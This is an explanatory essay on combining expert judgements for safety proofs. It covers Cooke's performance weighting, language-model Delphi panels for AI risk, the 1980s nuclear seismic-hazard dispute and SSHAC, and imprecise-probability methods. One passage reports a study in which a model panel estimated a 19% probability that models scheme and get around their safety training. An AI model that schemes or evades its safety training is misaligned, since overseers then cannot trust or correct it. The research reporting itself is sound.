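Critics have also disputed the tests. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. With the same approach, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none in an extended set of 40. Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five of each, so the experts deserve equal weight. If we leave out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert four to one, so the pool gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Repeating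 this for all ten tosses makes the weighted pool look about a hundred times less likely than it should. The objection is sound, and a later analysis of every possible split in 62 studies favoured performance weights. But Cooke has co-written much of the work that defends the method, so more tests by independent groups would be valuable.

The instability of the weights is a bigger problem for a proof, which has to use a specific set of weights. One panel on melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues held back three questions at a time, only eight experts ever received any weight, and seven of them had anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were missing. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests validate the method and not a specific set of weights.

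All of these tests also compare seed questions with other seed questions. The method assumes that someone who does well on seed questions will do well on the target questions, and analysts can rarely check this. For seed questions, Hanea and Nane prefer predictions from the same field and treat known facts from a neighbouring field as a last resort. In one study, the target was the effect of a parasite on an oyster species it had only recently infected. No data existed on this combination, so the analysts used seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and another parasite in the same species. Nobody knows how well skill on such seed questions carries over to the target questions.

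An expert's skill may not carry over between types of question. Hanea and Nane mention two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. An expert who is very good at estimating how often one sensor fails may therefore be bad at judging whether fog will blind two sensors at once.

### Eliciting the risks of AI

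Seed questions are especially hard to find for AI, because many of the relevant events have never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur. Human panels are also slow, and a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Several groups have therefore tried language models as panellists.

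*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of language models to quantify confidence in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. The panel was made up of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each playing a role such as economist or policy analyst. In a Delphi process, the copies gave probabilities, read a summary and revised their answers for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. The researchers then asked it about eight reasons to doubt a safety case concerning cyberattacks. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the concern that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, the possibility that models scheme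 and get around their safety training.

When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the answers typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but the panellists' agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because they were all the same small model, with training data that ended in October 2023. The final average also gave more weight to panellists whose answers changed least between rounds, whereas Cooke's method gives more weight to experts whose answers are more accurate.

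The arithmetic in the same paper is more informative than the estimates. One fragment of the safety case has seven components that must all hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to resolve many of the doubts before deployment, but they think 99.3% would be very hard to justify for claims about the future, such as whether executives would follow an emergency shutdown plan. Several independent arguments for the same claim could lower the confidence needed in each argument.

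Experts on AI risk often disagree widely. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to succeed in developing malware with help from AI models of different abilities. The panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used the IDEA protocol with nine experts, who differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human experts but predicted a lower total risk, with less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

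They ran each expert's estimates through the whole risk model and only then mixed the results. This is a good method for other analysts to copy because it keeps a pessimist's estimates together, which avoids the mistake of averaging each barrier's failure rate separately and then multiplying the averages.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested newer models on questions with known answers. Panels of five simulated experts estimated how often various AI agents had succeeded on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was about 5 to 6 percentage points. But the panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the task set, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals. A safety proof depends more on the ends of the range than on the middle, so this poor coverage matters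 more than the small average error.

Giving the panellists different roles adds little diversity. On one set of questions, first-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between roles played by the same model, and by 4.8 between models playing the same role. After discussion, the gaps were 0.5 and 4.4. A panel built from one model is therefore close to a single expert answering several times. Lorenz and Fritz consider the first-round spread and the disagreement between models better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

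### What a formal model can use

The percentiles are often the most useful product of an elicitation, before anyone fits a curve to them. Suppose an expert gives 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.2% as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a component's annual failure rate, and the limit is 0.5%. If the analyst spreads the probability evenly between percentiles and stops 10% beyond the range, the average failure rate is about 0.08%, well within the limit. But the expert gave a 5% chance of a rate above 0.2% without saying how far above. If all of that 5% is at a rate of 100%, the average is 5.1%, more than sixty times higher. If the expert can also justify a maximum of 1%, the average can't exceed about 0.16%, and the component passes whatever the shape of the curve. A proof about rare harm therefore also needs the expert's highest believable value, which the usual three percentiles don't include.

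Analysts should not average the ends of different experts' ranges. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which neither expert thinks likely. A proof meant to hold under both opinions must cover both ranges. Weighting the experts is useful if the modeller needs a single distribution, but the weights can change a lot with the choice of seed questions, so the verifier should check whether the conclusion also holds with equal weights.

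The record should also include the experts' reasons, because they can show that people answered different questions. In one of the studies that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, the panellists had to estimate the ransom in cases where the victim pays. The briefing listed a typical payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance of payment. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks. From the estimates alone, this looked like a disagreement about ransomware. After reading the reasoning, Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, and GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability.

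## How did nuclear engineers handle experts who disagreed about earthquakes?

In 1982 the US Geological Survey warned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, that an earthquake like the one that devastated Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might strike elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that seismologists don't agree on what causes them there. The NRC therefore had to rely on expert judgement, and by the end of the decade it had two large studies that contradicted each other.

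Both studies used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, set out the standard calculation. For each source of earthquakes, such as a fault, the analyst multiplies the yearly number of earthquakes, ν, by the fraction that would shake the site harder than level a. The analyst then adds up the sources:

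λ(a) = Σ νᵢ × P(shaking at the site exceeds a | earthquake in source i)

The fraction comes from a ground-motion model, a formula for how shaking grows with magnitude and fades with distance. The site's hazard curve plots λ(a) against a. Engineers usually use peak acceleration for a, measured in multiples of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out the NRC's study of 69 plant sites. Eleven seismicity experts mapped the sources and estimated their earthquake rates, five other experts supplied ground-motion models, and Livermore calculated the hazard for every pairing of a seismicity expert with a ground-motion expert (Sobel, *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, 1994). The plants' owners paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) for a separate study, in which six teams of geoscientists described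 the sources and EPRI's own analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models.

The two studies ranked the sites in about the same order, as a National Research Council panel later noted, but Livermore's mean probabilities were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The medians were closer, generally within a factor of two.

### Why the means differed more than the medians

Analysts often organize rival models in a logic tree. The tree forks wherever experts disagree, with one weighted branch for each model. Each path takes one branch at every fork and produces one hazard curve, and the curve's weight is the product of the branch weights along the path. Livermore generated its curves by random simulation instead of listing every path, but the effect on the mean is the same.

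In an invented example, experts disagree about whether 0.01 or 0.04 earthquakes a year occur near a plant, and the analyst gives these rates weights of 70% and 30%. The experts also disagree about what share of these earthquakes would produce more acceleration than the plant was built for. Three ground-motion models give 0.2%, 1% and 20%, with weights of 30%, 50% and 20%.

| Earthquakes per year | Share exceeding the design level | Weight of the path | Exceedances per 100,000 years |
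|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 21% | 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.2% | 9% | 8 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 35% | 10 |
| 0.04 | 1% | 15% | 40 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 14% | 200 |
| 0.04 | 20% | 6% | 800 |

To find a percentile, or fractile, the analyst adds the weights from the top until they reach the required share. The 15th percentile is 2, the median is 10 and the 85th percentile is 200. The mean, which is a linear pool of the six paths, is 87. The last path has 6% of the weight but contributes 48 of the 87. If the analyst drops the third ground-motion model and rescales the other weights, the mean falls to 13 while the median stays at 10.

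Something similar happened at Savannah River, a government nuclear site in South Carolina. Livermore's mean there came from 2,750 curves, 50 for each pair of experts. According to the Department of Energy's *Jack Benjamin and Associates Summary Issues* (1992), a chapter of the department's seismic standard DOE-STD-1024-92, the highest 21 curves supplied about half of the mean. The highest curve alone supplied 13% and implied a 1 in 7.6 chance each year of shaking above 0.25 g. At that rate, the chance of going forty years without such shaking would be less than 0.5%, and the historical record of the Southeast shows much less shaking than this curve implies.

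We can estimate how much of the gap came from the spread alone. Livermore found that its estimates for a site were close to lognormal, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. If R is the 85th percentile divided by the median, then for a lognormal distribution:

mean / median = exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln R / 1.04

The Department of Energy gives typical values of R, at 0.2 g, of about 3.5 for EPRI and 11.2 for Livermore. The formula then puts the mean at about 2 times the median for EPRI and 15 times for Livermore. Even with identical medians, the means would have differed by a factor of about seven. This factor is rough because EPRI's estimates were not lognormal. The formula also shows how a mean can lie above the 85th percentile, as Livermore's generally did.

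### The dispute over expert 5

Much of the spread in Livermore's results came from one of its ground-motion experts, identified in the documents only as "expert 5". Livermore acknowledged that its results were extremely sensitive to his model, especially at sites on rock, and argued that the mean was therefore a poor way to compare sites.

Expert 5 had few eastern recordings, so he used intensity, a scale based on an earthquake's effects on people and buildings. He combined Californian data on how acceleration relates to intensity with eastern data on how intensity fades with distance. The consultancy Risk Engineering objected that the Californian relation might not hold in the east, where earthquakes differ in frequency, duration and wave type, and that combining the two relations this way biases the result. It also compared the models with recordings of the 1988 Saguenay earthquake in Quebec.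 No model fitted at every distance from 40 to 200 kilometres, but expert 5's was generally inconsistent with the data. Risk Engineering recommended leaving him out.

The Department of Energy had to decide whether to include expert 5, because it needed one design acceleration for each of its sites. A draft of its standard included him, on the grounds that it was better to err on the side of caution until Livermore and EPRI settled their differences. In a comment that the Department of Energy (1992) published with the standard, a commenter objected that including him raised the design acceleration by about 25 to 40%. The commenter added that small margins of caution at each stage of an evaluation can together double or triple the final requirement.

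The 25 to 40% is the commenter's own estimate. The main text of the standard has a similar figure for a different quantity. Leaving out expert 5 generally reduces R, Livermore's ratio of the 85th percentile to the median, by 20 to 40%. At 0.2 g, the typical R drops from 11.2 to 7.2. The Department of Energy left him out in the final version, by which time he had changed his model.

The Department of Energy also declined to use either study's mean. Its *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) tells engineers to read an acceleration from each study's median curve at the required probability, take the geometric average, and multiply by 1.80 or 1.65 to allow for uncertainty. If the medians are 0.10 g and 0.15 g at a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, the 1.80 multiplier gives a design acceleration of 0.22 g. The department derived the multipliers using only values between the 15th and 85th percentiles.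 This makes the result stable but excludes any correct minority view outside that range.

There were good reasons to distrust the estimates at both extremes. The Department of Energy's *Risk Engineering, Inc. Summary Issues* (1992) reports that one Livermore expert gave a range of 20 days to 2,290 years for the interval between earthquakes above magnitude 5 near Charleston. The upper end is longer than the estimated interval between repeats of the far larger 1886 earthquake. At the other extreme, one of EPRI's teams gave a low probability that the zone containing Savannah River was active at all, although earthquakes had occurred nearby.

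### Asking the same experts again

In 1992 Livermore began to interview its experts again, and found that its original questions had caused much of the spread. Seismologists describe the yearly number N of earthquakes above magnitude m with the equation log₁₀ N = a − bm. In the 1980s Livermore had asked experts by questionnaire for a and b, with a range for each. Suppose an expert puts a between 2.5 and 3.5 and b between 0.8 and 1.2. The expert may never have noticed that, together, these modest-looking ranges allow an earthquake above magnitude 6 anywhere from once in 20 years to once in 50,000 years.

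In the new interviews, Livermore showed the experts what their earlier answers implied alongside the historical record, then asked directly for the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes. Sobel reports that the experts' preferred values barely changed, but every expert's uncertainty shrank significantly. The new answers and revised ground-motion models together lowered Livermore's mean probability of exceeding 0.2 g by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. This narrowed the gap with EPRI, which had not revised its study.

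This is strong evidence that the questionnaires had inflated the disagreement, but weaker evidence that the new figures are right. Livermore had told the experts what was wrong with the earlier method, and EPRI's lower results were already public, so both may have influenced the new answers.

### The SSHAC process

In 1993 the NRC, the Energy Department and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), a group of seven led by Robert Budnitz. The sponsors first wanted it to reconcile the two studies, but it wrote a guide for future studies instead. Its main conclusion was that hazard studies differ more because of their procedures than because of their science. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) lists some faults in earlier work: experts had met too little, sponsors had fixed the pooling formula in advance, and nobody was clearly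 responsible for the combined result.

Earlier studies had also confused the experts' roles, so SSHAC separated them. A proponent defends a particular model. An evaluator judges all the models, including those of rivals. An integrator estimates what the whole community of informed scientists would conclude. SSHAC sought agreement only that a probability distribution fairly represented the range of informed opinion. This is easier to achieve than agreement on the right model, or even on one distribution as the experts' personal belief.

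The number of people involved depends on how difficult and important the question is. At level 1, a technical integrator (one person or a small team) reviews the literature and assigns the weights. At level 2, the integrator also consults the scientists behind the main models, and at level 3 brings them together to debate. Level 4 adds a panel of expert evaluators, led by a technical facilitator/integrator who runs their discussions, interviews them individually and combines their judgements. A large study can cost more than a million dollars.

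SSHAC also allowed the facilitator to reduce the weight of an outlier. Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as an expert whose interpretation is far from all the others and who can't support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. In one earlier study, an expert had said it was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would strike throughout the Northeast. Equal weighting on a panel of five gives such a view 20% of the weight. But if the panel agrees that only one seismologist in a hundred would hold it, the facilitator can give it 1%. If we do the same to the third ground-motion model in the invented tree, the mean falls from 87 to 17 exceedances per 100,000 years, while the median stays at 10.

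A decision with so large an effect needs outside scrutiny, because the experts who judge the outlier's evidence disagree with the outlier. SSHAC strongly recommends participatory peer review, in which reviewers follow a study while it can still be changed. Reviewers who help to shape a study may find it harder to criticize afterwards. The National Research Council's panel faced this problem when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked it to comment on SSHAC's drafts, and it agreed to do so only while keeping its independence from SSHAC.

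Budnitz and colleagues said the goal was to represent the "center, the body, and the range" of interpretations that the informed technical community would hold. Roughly, the center is the best estimate, the body covers the interpretations given most weight, and the range includes the most extreme credible views. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) instead uses the phrase "technically defensible interpretations", which puts more emphasis on the evidence for a view and less on how many scientists hold it. The guidelines also give more attention to level 3, which now includes workshops on the data, alternative models and preliminary results. Analysts have used the SSHAC process in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

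### What do the weights mean?

The weights at a fork are the probabilities that each branch is true only if exactly one branch is true. Ground-motion models rarely meet this condition, because all of them may be somewhat wrong. Several may also depend on the same recordings, so adding a near-copy of a model gives extra weight to its assumptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a complaint on file that the Livermore and EPRI studies "manipulated statistically" the opinions of experts.

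SSHAC's approach partly answers this, because its weights represent the credibility of each interpretation among informed scientists, and an integrator can depart from a fixed formula. But engineers then use the weights to calculate an annual probability of dangerous shaking, which treats each weight as the chance that its model is right. A model favoured by a third of seismologists does not necessarily have a one in three chance of being right.

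A tree also gives no weight to possibilities that nobody included. At some sites, EPRI's description of the surrounding zone included no earthquakes above magnitude 5. SSHAC tries to prevent such omissions by requiring a search for the full range of supportable views, and the 2018 guidelines explain when to revise a study because of new findings. Until somebody discovers a missing branch and a revision adds it, the calculated hazard may be too low.

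Following a careful process doesn't show that the result is true. SSHAC would consider its guide successful if separate groups following it got results that overlapped within their uncertainty, but two groups can agree because they share a mistake. Unlike Cooke's classical model, SSHAC also doesn't score experts on questions with known answers. The National Research Council's panel warned that no statistical analysis can fully make up for incomplete data. The panel took no position on whether probabilistic analysis is better than the older method of designing for a specific large earthquake.

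No site has records long enough to test a claim about shaking expected once in 10,000 years, so analysts need a documented argument that others can criticize. This is the best defence of the process, and it is reasonable for the hazard curve as a whole. But some of the curve's inputs can be tested, and such tests exposed several of the worst estimates in the 1980s studies.

### Later studies and earthquakes

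After falling, the hazard estimates rose for some plants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Design and Seismic Safety Considerations* (2011), an NRC assessment in 2010 found that shaking above the design level was still unlikely at plants in the central and eastern United States, but more likely at some of them than earlier estimates had suggested. In March 2011 the NRC selected 27 reactors for priority review. The increase came from the Geological Survey's updated hazard estimates, not from expert 5's model, so it doesn't vindicate him.

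The NRC and EPRI, which had backed the rival studies of the 1980s, then worked with the Energy Department on a joint model of earthquake sources. PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* describes the work as a SSHAC level 3 project that ran from April 2008 to December 2011. The new model replaced the source models in use since the late 1980s, and the NRC asked plants to use it to reassess their earthquake hazard.

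In August 2011 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake near Mineral, Virginia, shook the North Anna nuclear plant beyond its design level. The reactors shut down safely and the plant suffered no serious damage, since engineers build in a margin above the design level. One such event is weak evidence about which hazard estimates were right. Between 1989 and 2011, the 69 sites in Livermore's study accumulated roughly 1,500 site-years. The probability of exactly one exceedance in that time would be about 13% if the average chance of exceeding the design level were 1 in 10,000 a year, and about 33% if it were 1 in 1,000. Even treating the sites as independent, one exceedance is less than three times as likely at the higher rate.

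The Mineral earthquake is more informative about ground motion, because many instruments at different distances can record a single event. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used data from the earthquake to study how widely shaking varies around a model's prediction.

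## What can a set of probability distributions express that one cannot?

Opinion pools and logic trees need a weight for every expert or model, and the result can depend heavily on weights that nobody can justify. Analysts can avoid choosing weights by keeping every distribution they can't rule out and calculating the smallest and largest probability of harm across the set. If even the largest is within the limit, the system passes without anyone having to settle which expert is right.

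The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed this idea into a theory, Levi in a 1980 book and Walley in a 1991 book. Researchers now call the field imprecise probability.

### Lower and upper expectations

A credal set, to use Levi's term, is convex, which means that if it contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them. It is also closed, which means that it includes its own boundary. Škulj (2025), in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*, gives the standard definitions for a credal set M and a quantity f, such as the cost of an accident:

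- Lower expectation of f: the minimum of E_p[f] over all distributions p in M
- Upper expectation of f: the maximum of E_p[f] over all distributions p in M

If f equals 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its lower and upper expectations are the event's lower and upper probabilities. The upper probability of harm is 1 minus the lower probability of no harm.

With finitely many outcomes and linear constraints, a computer can find both by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum. The unknowns are the probabilities of the outcomes, and each expert judgement becomes a constraint. Suppose experts agree that a plant has a 1% to 4% annual chance of an accident, and that a major accident is at most a quarter as likely as a minor one. A minor accident costs $1 million and a major one $20 million. The allowed pairs of probabilities form a four-sided region.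 Expected cost is linear in the probabilities, so its extremes lie at the corners:

| Minor accident | Major accident | Expected annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | $10,000 |
| 4% | 0% | $40,000 |
| 0.8% | 0.2% | $48,000 |
| 3.2% | 0.8% | $192,000 |

The expected cost is therefore between $10,000 and $192,000. A verifier that checks these four distributions has in effect checked the infinitely many others in the region. Proofs over sets of transition models, which describe systems that act many times, use the same fact.

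A set also keeps information that separate intervals lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a blue marble could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and so could the probability of drawing a yellow one. We couldn't tell from these intervals alone that the two probabilities add up to 2/3, but we could tell from the set, because every distribution in it satisfies that condition.

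Sets can also express ignorance about how events are related. If each of two sensors fails once in 1,000 uses, and we know nothing else, they fail together between never and once in 1,000 uses. This range includes the earlier example of fog that blinds both sensors. But its upper end is 1,000 times the rate for independent sensors, so the second sensor doesn't strengthen the proof until somebody finds evidence about how their failures are related.

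### Two prices instead of one

The statistician Bruno de Finetti interpreted a probability as a price. Someone who thinks rain is 30% likely regards 30 cents as fair for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and would buy or sell at that price. Walley's theory allows two prices. The lower probability is the highest price at which a person would buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. At prices between the two, they would neither buy nor sell. Miranda (2012) notes that, with little information, giving two prices can be preferable to giving one precise price that may be wrong.

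A safety limit can be expressed as a condition on a gamble. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) calls a gamble marginally desirable if its expected gain is at least zero under every distribution in the set. If a gamble pays 0.005 for certain and loses 1 if harm occurs, its lowest expected gain is 0.005 minus the upper probability of harm. The gamble is therefore marginally desirable exactly when that upper probability is at most 0.5%.

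In the same paper, Singh and colleagues show why convexity matters in practice. They ask when a regulator that sees only test results can design licences that attract every compliant AI provider and no others. They prove that this is possible only if the non-compliant distributions of test results form a credal set. Otherwise a provider could pass by switching at random between two models that would each fail. A checklist usually violates this condition, because a provider is non-compliant if it fails any one of several items.

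Often the analyst needs only a set called a probability box, or p-box. It contains every distribution whose cumulative curve (the probability that a quantity is at most x, for each x) lies between two given curves. An expert can define one by giving percentiles and a maximum. For the component discussed earlier, such answers put the average annual failure rate between about 0.04% and 0.16%. The lower figure comes from placing all the probability as low as the answers allow, and the upper figure from placing it as high as they allow.

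### From expert judgements to a set

The most direct method takes the convex hull of the experts' distributions, which contains every weighted average of them. For the three experts who put the annual probability of harm at 0.1%, 0.2% and 2%, the lower probability is 0.1% and the upper probability is 2%. The system fails the 0.5% limit because the upper probability exceeds it, and the range shows an engineer that the experts disagree.

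The hull avoids some of the faults of opinion pools. If two experts both assign a 1% probability to fire and flood together, every distribution in the hull does too, however much the experts disagree about each hazard. Updating the experts' distributions on new evidence and then taking the hull also gives the same set as taking the hull first and then updating every distribution in it.

Independence is harder to preserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it conflicts with Levi's insistence on convexity, because averaging can create dependence, as it did for the two barriers discussed earlier. An analyst can drop convexity and keep only the experts' own distributions. This does not change the range of probabilities for a single event, because the lowest and highest values come from the experts' own distributions. With or without convexity, the probability that both barriers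 fail is between 0.000001 and 0.01.

However, the hull doesn't always contain the right answer. If the three experts had independent evidence and shared a prior of 0.1%, the correct combined probability was 3.9%, almost twice the hull's upper bound. The hull covers disagreement over which expert is right, but not the possibility that several of them have separate evidence pointing the same way.

When experts give ranges, the analyst can instead take their intersection. Ranges of 0.1–0.6% and 0.3–2% overlap at 0.3–0.6%. This is correct if each range is certain to contain the truth. If a third expert says 1–4%, the intersection is empty, so at least one range is wrong. Intersecting 90% ranges is dangerous because the ranges of three well-calibrated experts might all contain the truth only 70% of the time, and most experts are not well calibrated.

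A third option, contamination, starts from one central distribution P₀ and allows a fraction ε of the probability to go anywhere. The set contains every distribution of the form (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, where Q can be any distribution at all. The upper probability of harm is then:

(1 − ε) × P₀(harm) + ε

If the central estimate is 0.2% and ε is 1%, the upper probability is 1.2%. To meet the 0.5% limit, ε can be at most 0.3%, so the experts would need to be 99.7% confident in the central distribution. Contamination works well when one model has strong support, but not when experts disagree about which model should be central.

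### When one expert determines the bound

In a hull of expert estimates, the highest estimate alone sets the upper probability. If a thousand experts said 0.1% and one said 2%, the system would still fail its safety requirement, which is known as the veto problem. In Livermore's study of Savannah River, the upper bound would have come from the highest curve, which the historical record contradicts.

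Evidence may not remove the extreme view either. The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' theorem to each distribution in it. An expert who is certain that the annual probability is 2% will still say 2% after any number of years without harm. Similarly, a set that allows every probability from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis normally still does so after an update, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming to know nothing, and pointed out that sets nearly as wide can still lead to useful conclusions.

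Analysts can remove experts who score badly on seed questions, as in Cooke's classical model. But an expert who scores badly may still be the only one who knows about an unusual kind of failure.

Analysts can also remove distributions that made the observed evidence very improbable, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as needing more work. Suppose the system has run for 500 years in total, across many copies, without causing harm. The probability of this record is 61% if the annual probability of harm is 0.1%, 37% if it is 0.2%, and 0.004% if it is 2%. One possible rule drops any expert whose figure made the record less than a twentieth as likely as the best-fitting figure did. This rule removes the third expert, so the upper probability falls to 0.2% and the system passes. After only 100 years without harm, the same rule would have kept the third expert.

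Suppose the analyst instead starts with every constant rate from 0.1% to 2%, not just the experts' three. After 500 years, the same rule keeps rates up to 0.70%, and the system fails. So the verdict depends on the cutoff and on whether the set should include rates that no expert proposed. The method also assumes that the coming year will resemble the past 500.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes another approach, from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who give each distribution a reliability score and ignore distributions that score too low. Somebody has to choose these scores, and the experts may disagree about them as much as they did about the weights in a pool.

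A compromise is to limit the weights without fixing them. If the third expert can have at most 10% of the weight, the upper probability is 0.38% and the system passes. At 20%, it is 0.56% and the system fails. This seems better than excluding the expert, because it shows how much weight the minority view needs to change the verdict.

### How learning can widen the range

Suppose we independently toss a fair coin and a second coin whose probability of heads, θ, is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who has seen both results tells us only whether they match.

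- Both coins land heads with probability ½θ.
- Both land tails with probability ½(1 − θ).
- They match with probability ½θ + ½(1 − θ) = ½.

The probability that the fair coin landed heads, given a match, is therefore ½θ ÷ ½ = θ. We began with exactly 0.5 and now have the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the coins don't match, the probability is 1 − θ, which again could be anything from 0 to 1. This widening is called dilation, and *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) studies when it occurs.

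The philosopher Roger White argued that dilation makes imprecise probabilities irrational. He reasoned that if we know our probability will be the interval from 0 to 1 whatever we learn, it should be that interval already. But the two outcomes lead to different sets of distributions, even though the interval for heads is the same. For someone who thinks θ is 0.9, a match is good evidence of heads and a mismatch is good evidence of tails, while for someone who thinks θ is 0.1, the reverse is true. People who disagree about θ would therefore move apart in their probabilities for heads after learning the outcome, and none of them would be reasoning badly.

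Pedersen and Wheeler stress in *Demystifying Dilation* that dilation requires possible dependence between the event and the evidence. The two tosses are independent, but the first toss and the match are independent only if θ is exactly 0.5. If we knew the first toss and the match were independent, the probability would stay at 0.5.

Dilation conflicts with I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information is always worth having for someone who maximizes expected utility. It can also cause practical trouble. Suppose a system has a 0.4% probability of causing harm, and a warning light shows green half the time and amber half the time. Nobody knows how the colours relate to harm. All the harm might occur under green, or all of it under amber, so the upper probability is 0.8% after either colour. The system therefore meets the 0.5% limit before anyone looks at the light but fails it afterwards, whichever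 colour shows.

Operators who re-verify a system after each period could face this problem if they don't know how reliable their monitor is. They could study how the monitor's readings relate to failures. They could also decide before seeing the light whether to run the system regardless of what it shows, a plan that still has a 0.4% probability of harm. Or they could use a different update rule. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* that no single operation counts as "the" update of an imprecise model, and AI safety researchers have proposed one called the infra-Bayesian rule.

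### Choosing between options

With a single distribution, the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. With a set, each option has a range of expected utilities, and the ranges may overlap. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, sets out the main rules:

- Maximin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on an axiomatic basis in 1989, picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.
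- E-admissibility, Levi's rule, allows an option if at least one distribution in the set makes it the best of all.
- Maximality, which Walley favoured, allows an option unless some other single option is better under every distribution.

These rules can give different results. In the autonomous car example, suppose there are four designs and the limit is 10 collisions per 100,000 trips. The set contains every mixture of cautious and aggressive traffic.

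| Design | Collisions, cautious traffic | Collisions, aggressive traffic | Maximin | E-admissible | Maximal | Always within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 15 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | 14 | 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 9 | 9 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | 8 | 16 | No | No | No | No |

Design D is worse than A in both kinds of traffic, so all three rules reject it. Design C is never the best. A is better than C when the probability of aggressive traffic is below one half, B is better than C when it is above one half, and both are better at exactly one half, where they average 8 collisions each. Levi's rule therefore excludes C, although C is the only design that always meets the limit.

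A safety threshold uses the same worst case as maximin expected utility, applied to harm alone. Maximin compares options and always selects at least one, but a threshold can reject them all. If any design passes the threshold, so does the one with the lowest upper probability of harm. E-admissibility is a poor test for safety because it could approve a dangerous design based on the most optimistic expert's probabilities.

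### Is imprecise belief rational?

Levi, Walley, James Joyce and others argue that the evidence itself may not support a precise probability. A conventional analyst assigns heads a probability of 0.5 both for a coin that has landed heads in half of many tosses and for a coin that nobody has ever tossed. The first 0.5 is based on evidence, while the second is based only on having no reason to favour either side. A set can represent the first as exactly 0.5 and the second as the interval from 0 to 1. Some philosophers still think that a perfectly rational person would never need a set, and that any imprecision comes from limited time or computing power.

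Defenders of precise probability answer that the difference appears when new data arrive, since one more toss should hardly change the first probability but may change the second a lot. This is true, but expected utility gives no reason to prefer a bet on the first coin if both have a probability of 0.5 for the next toss. Many people do prefer such bets. With Ellsberg's urn, they would rather bet on red than on blue, yet would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution can explain both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. Maximin expected utility allows both, since red has a guaranteed probability of 1/3 and "blue or yellow" has a guaranteed probability of 2/3. Some experiments have found this pattern less common than earlier experiments suggested.

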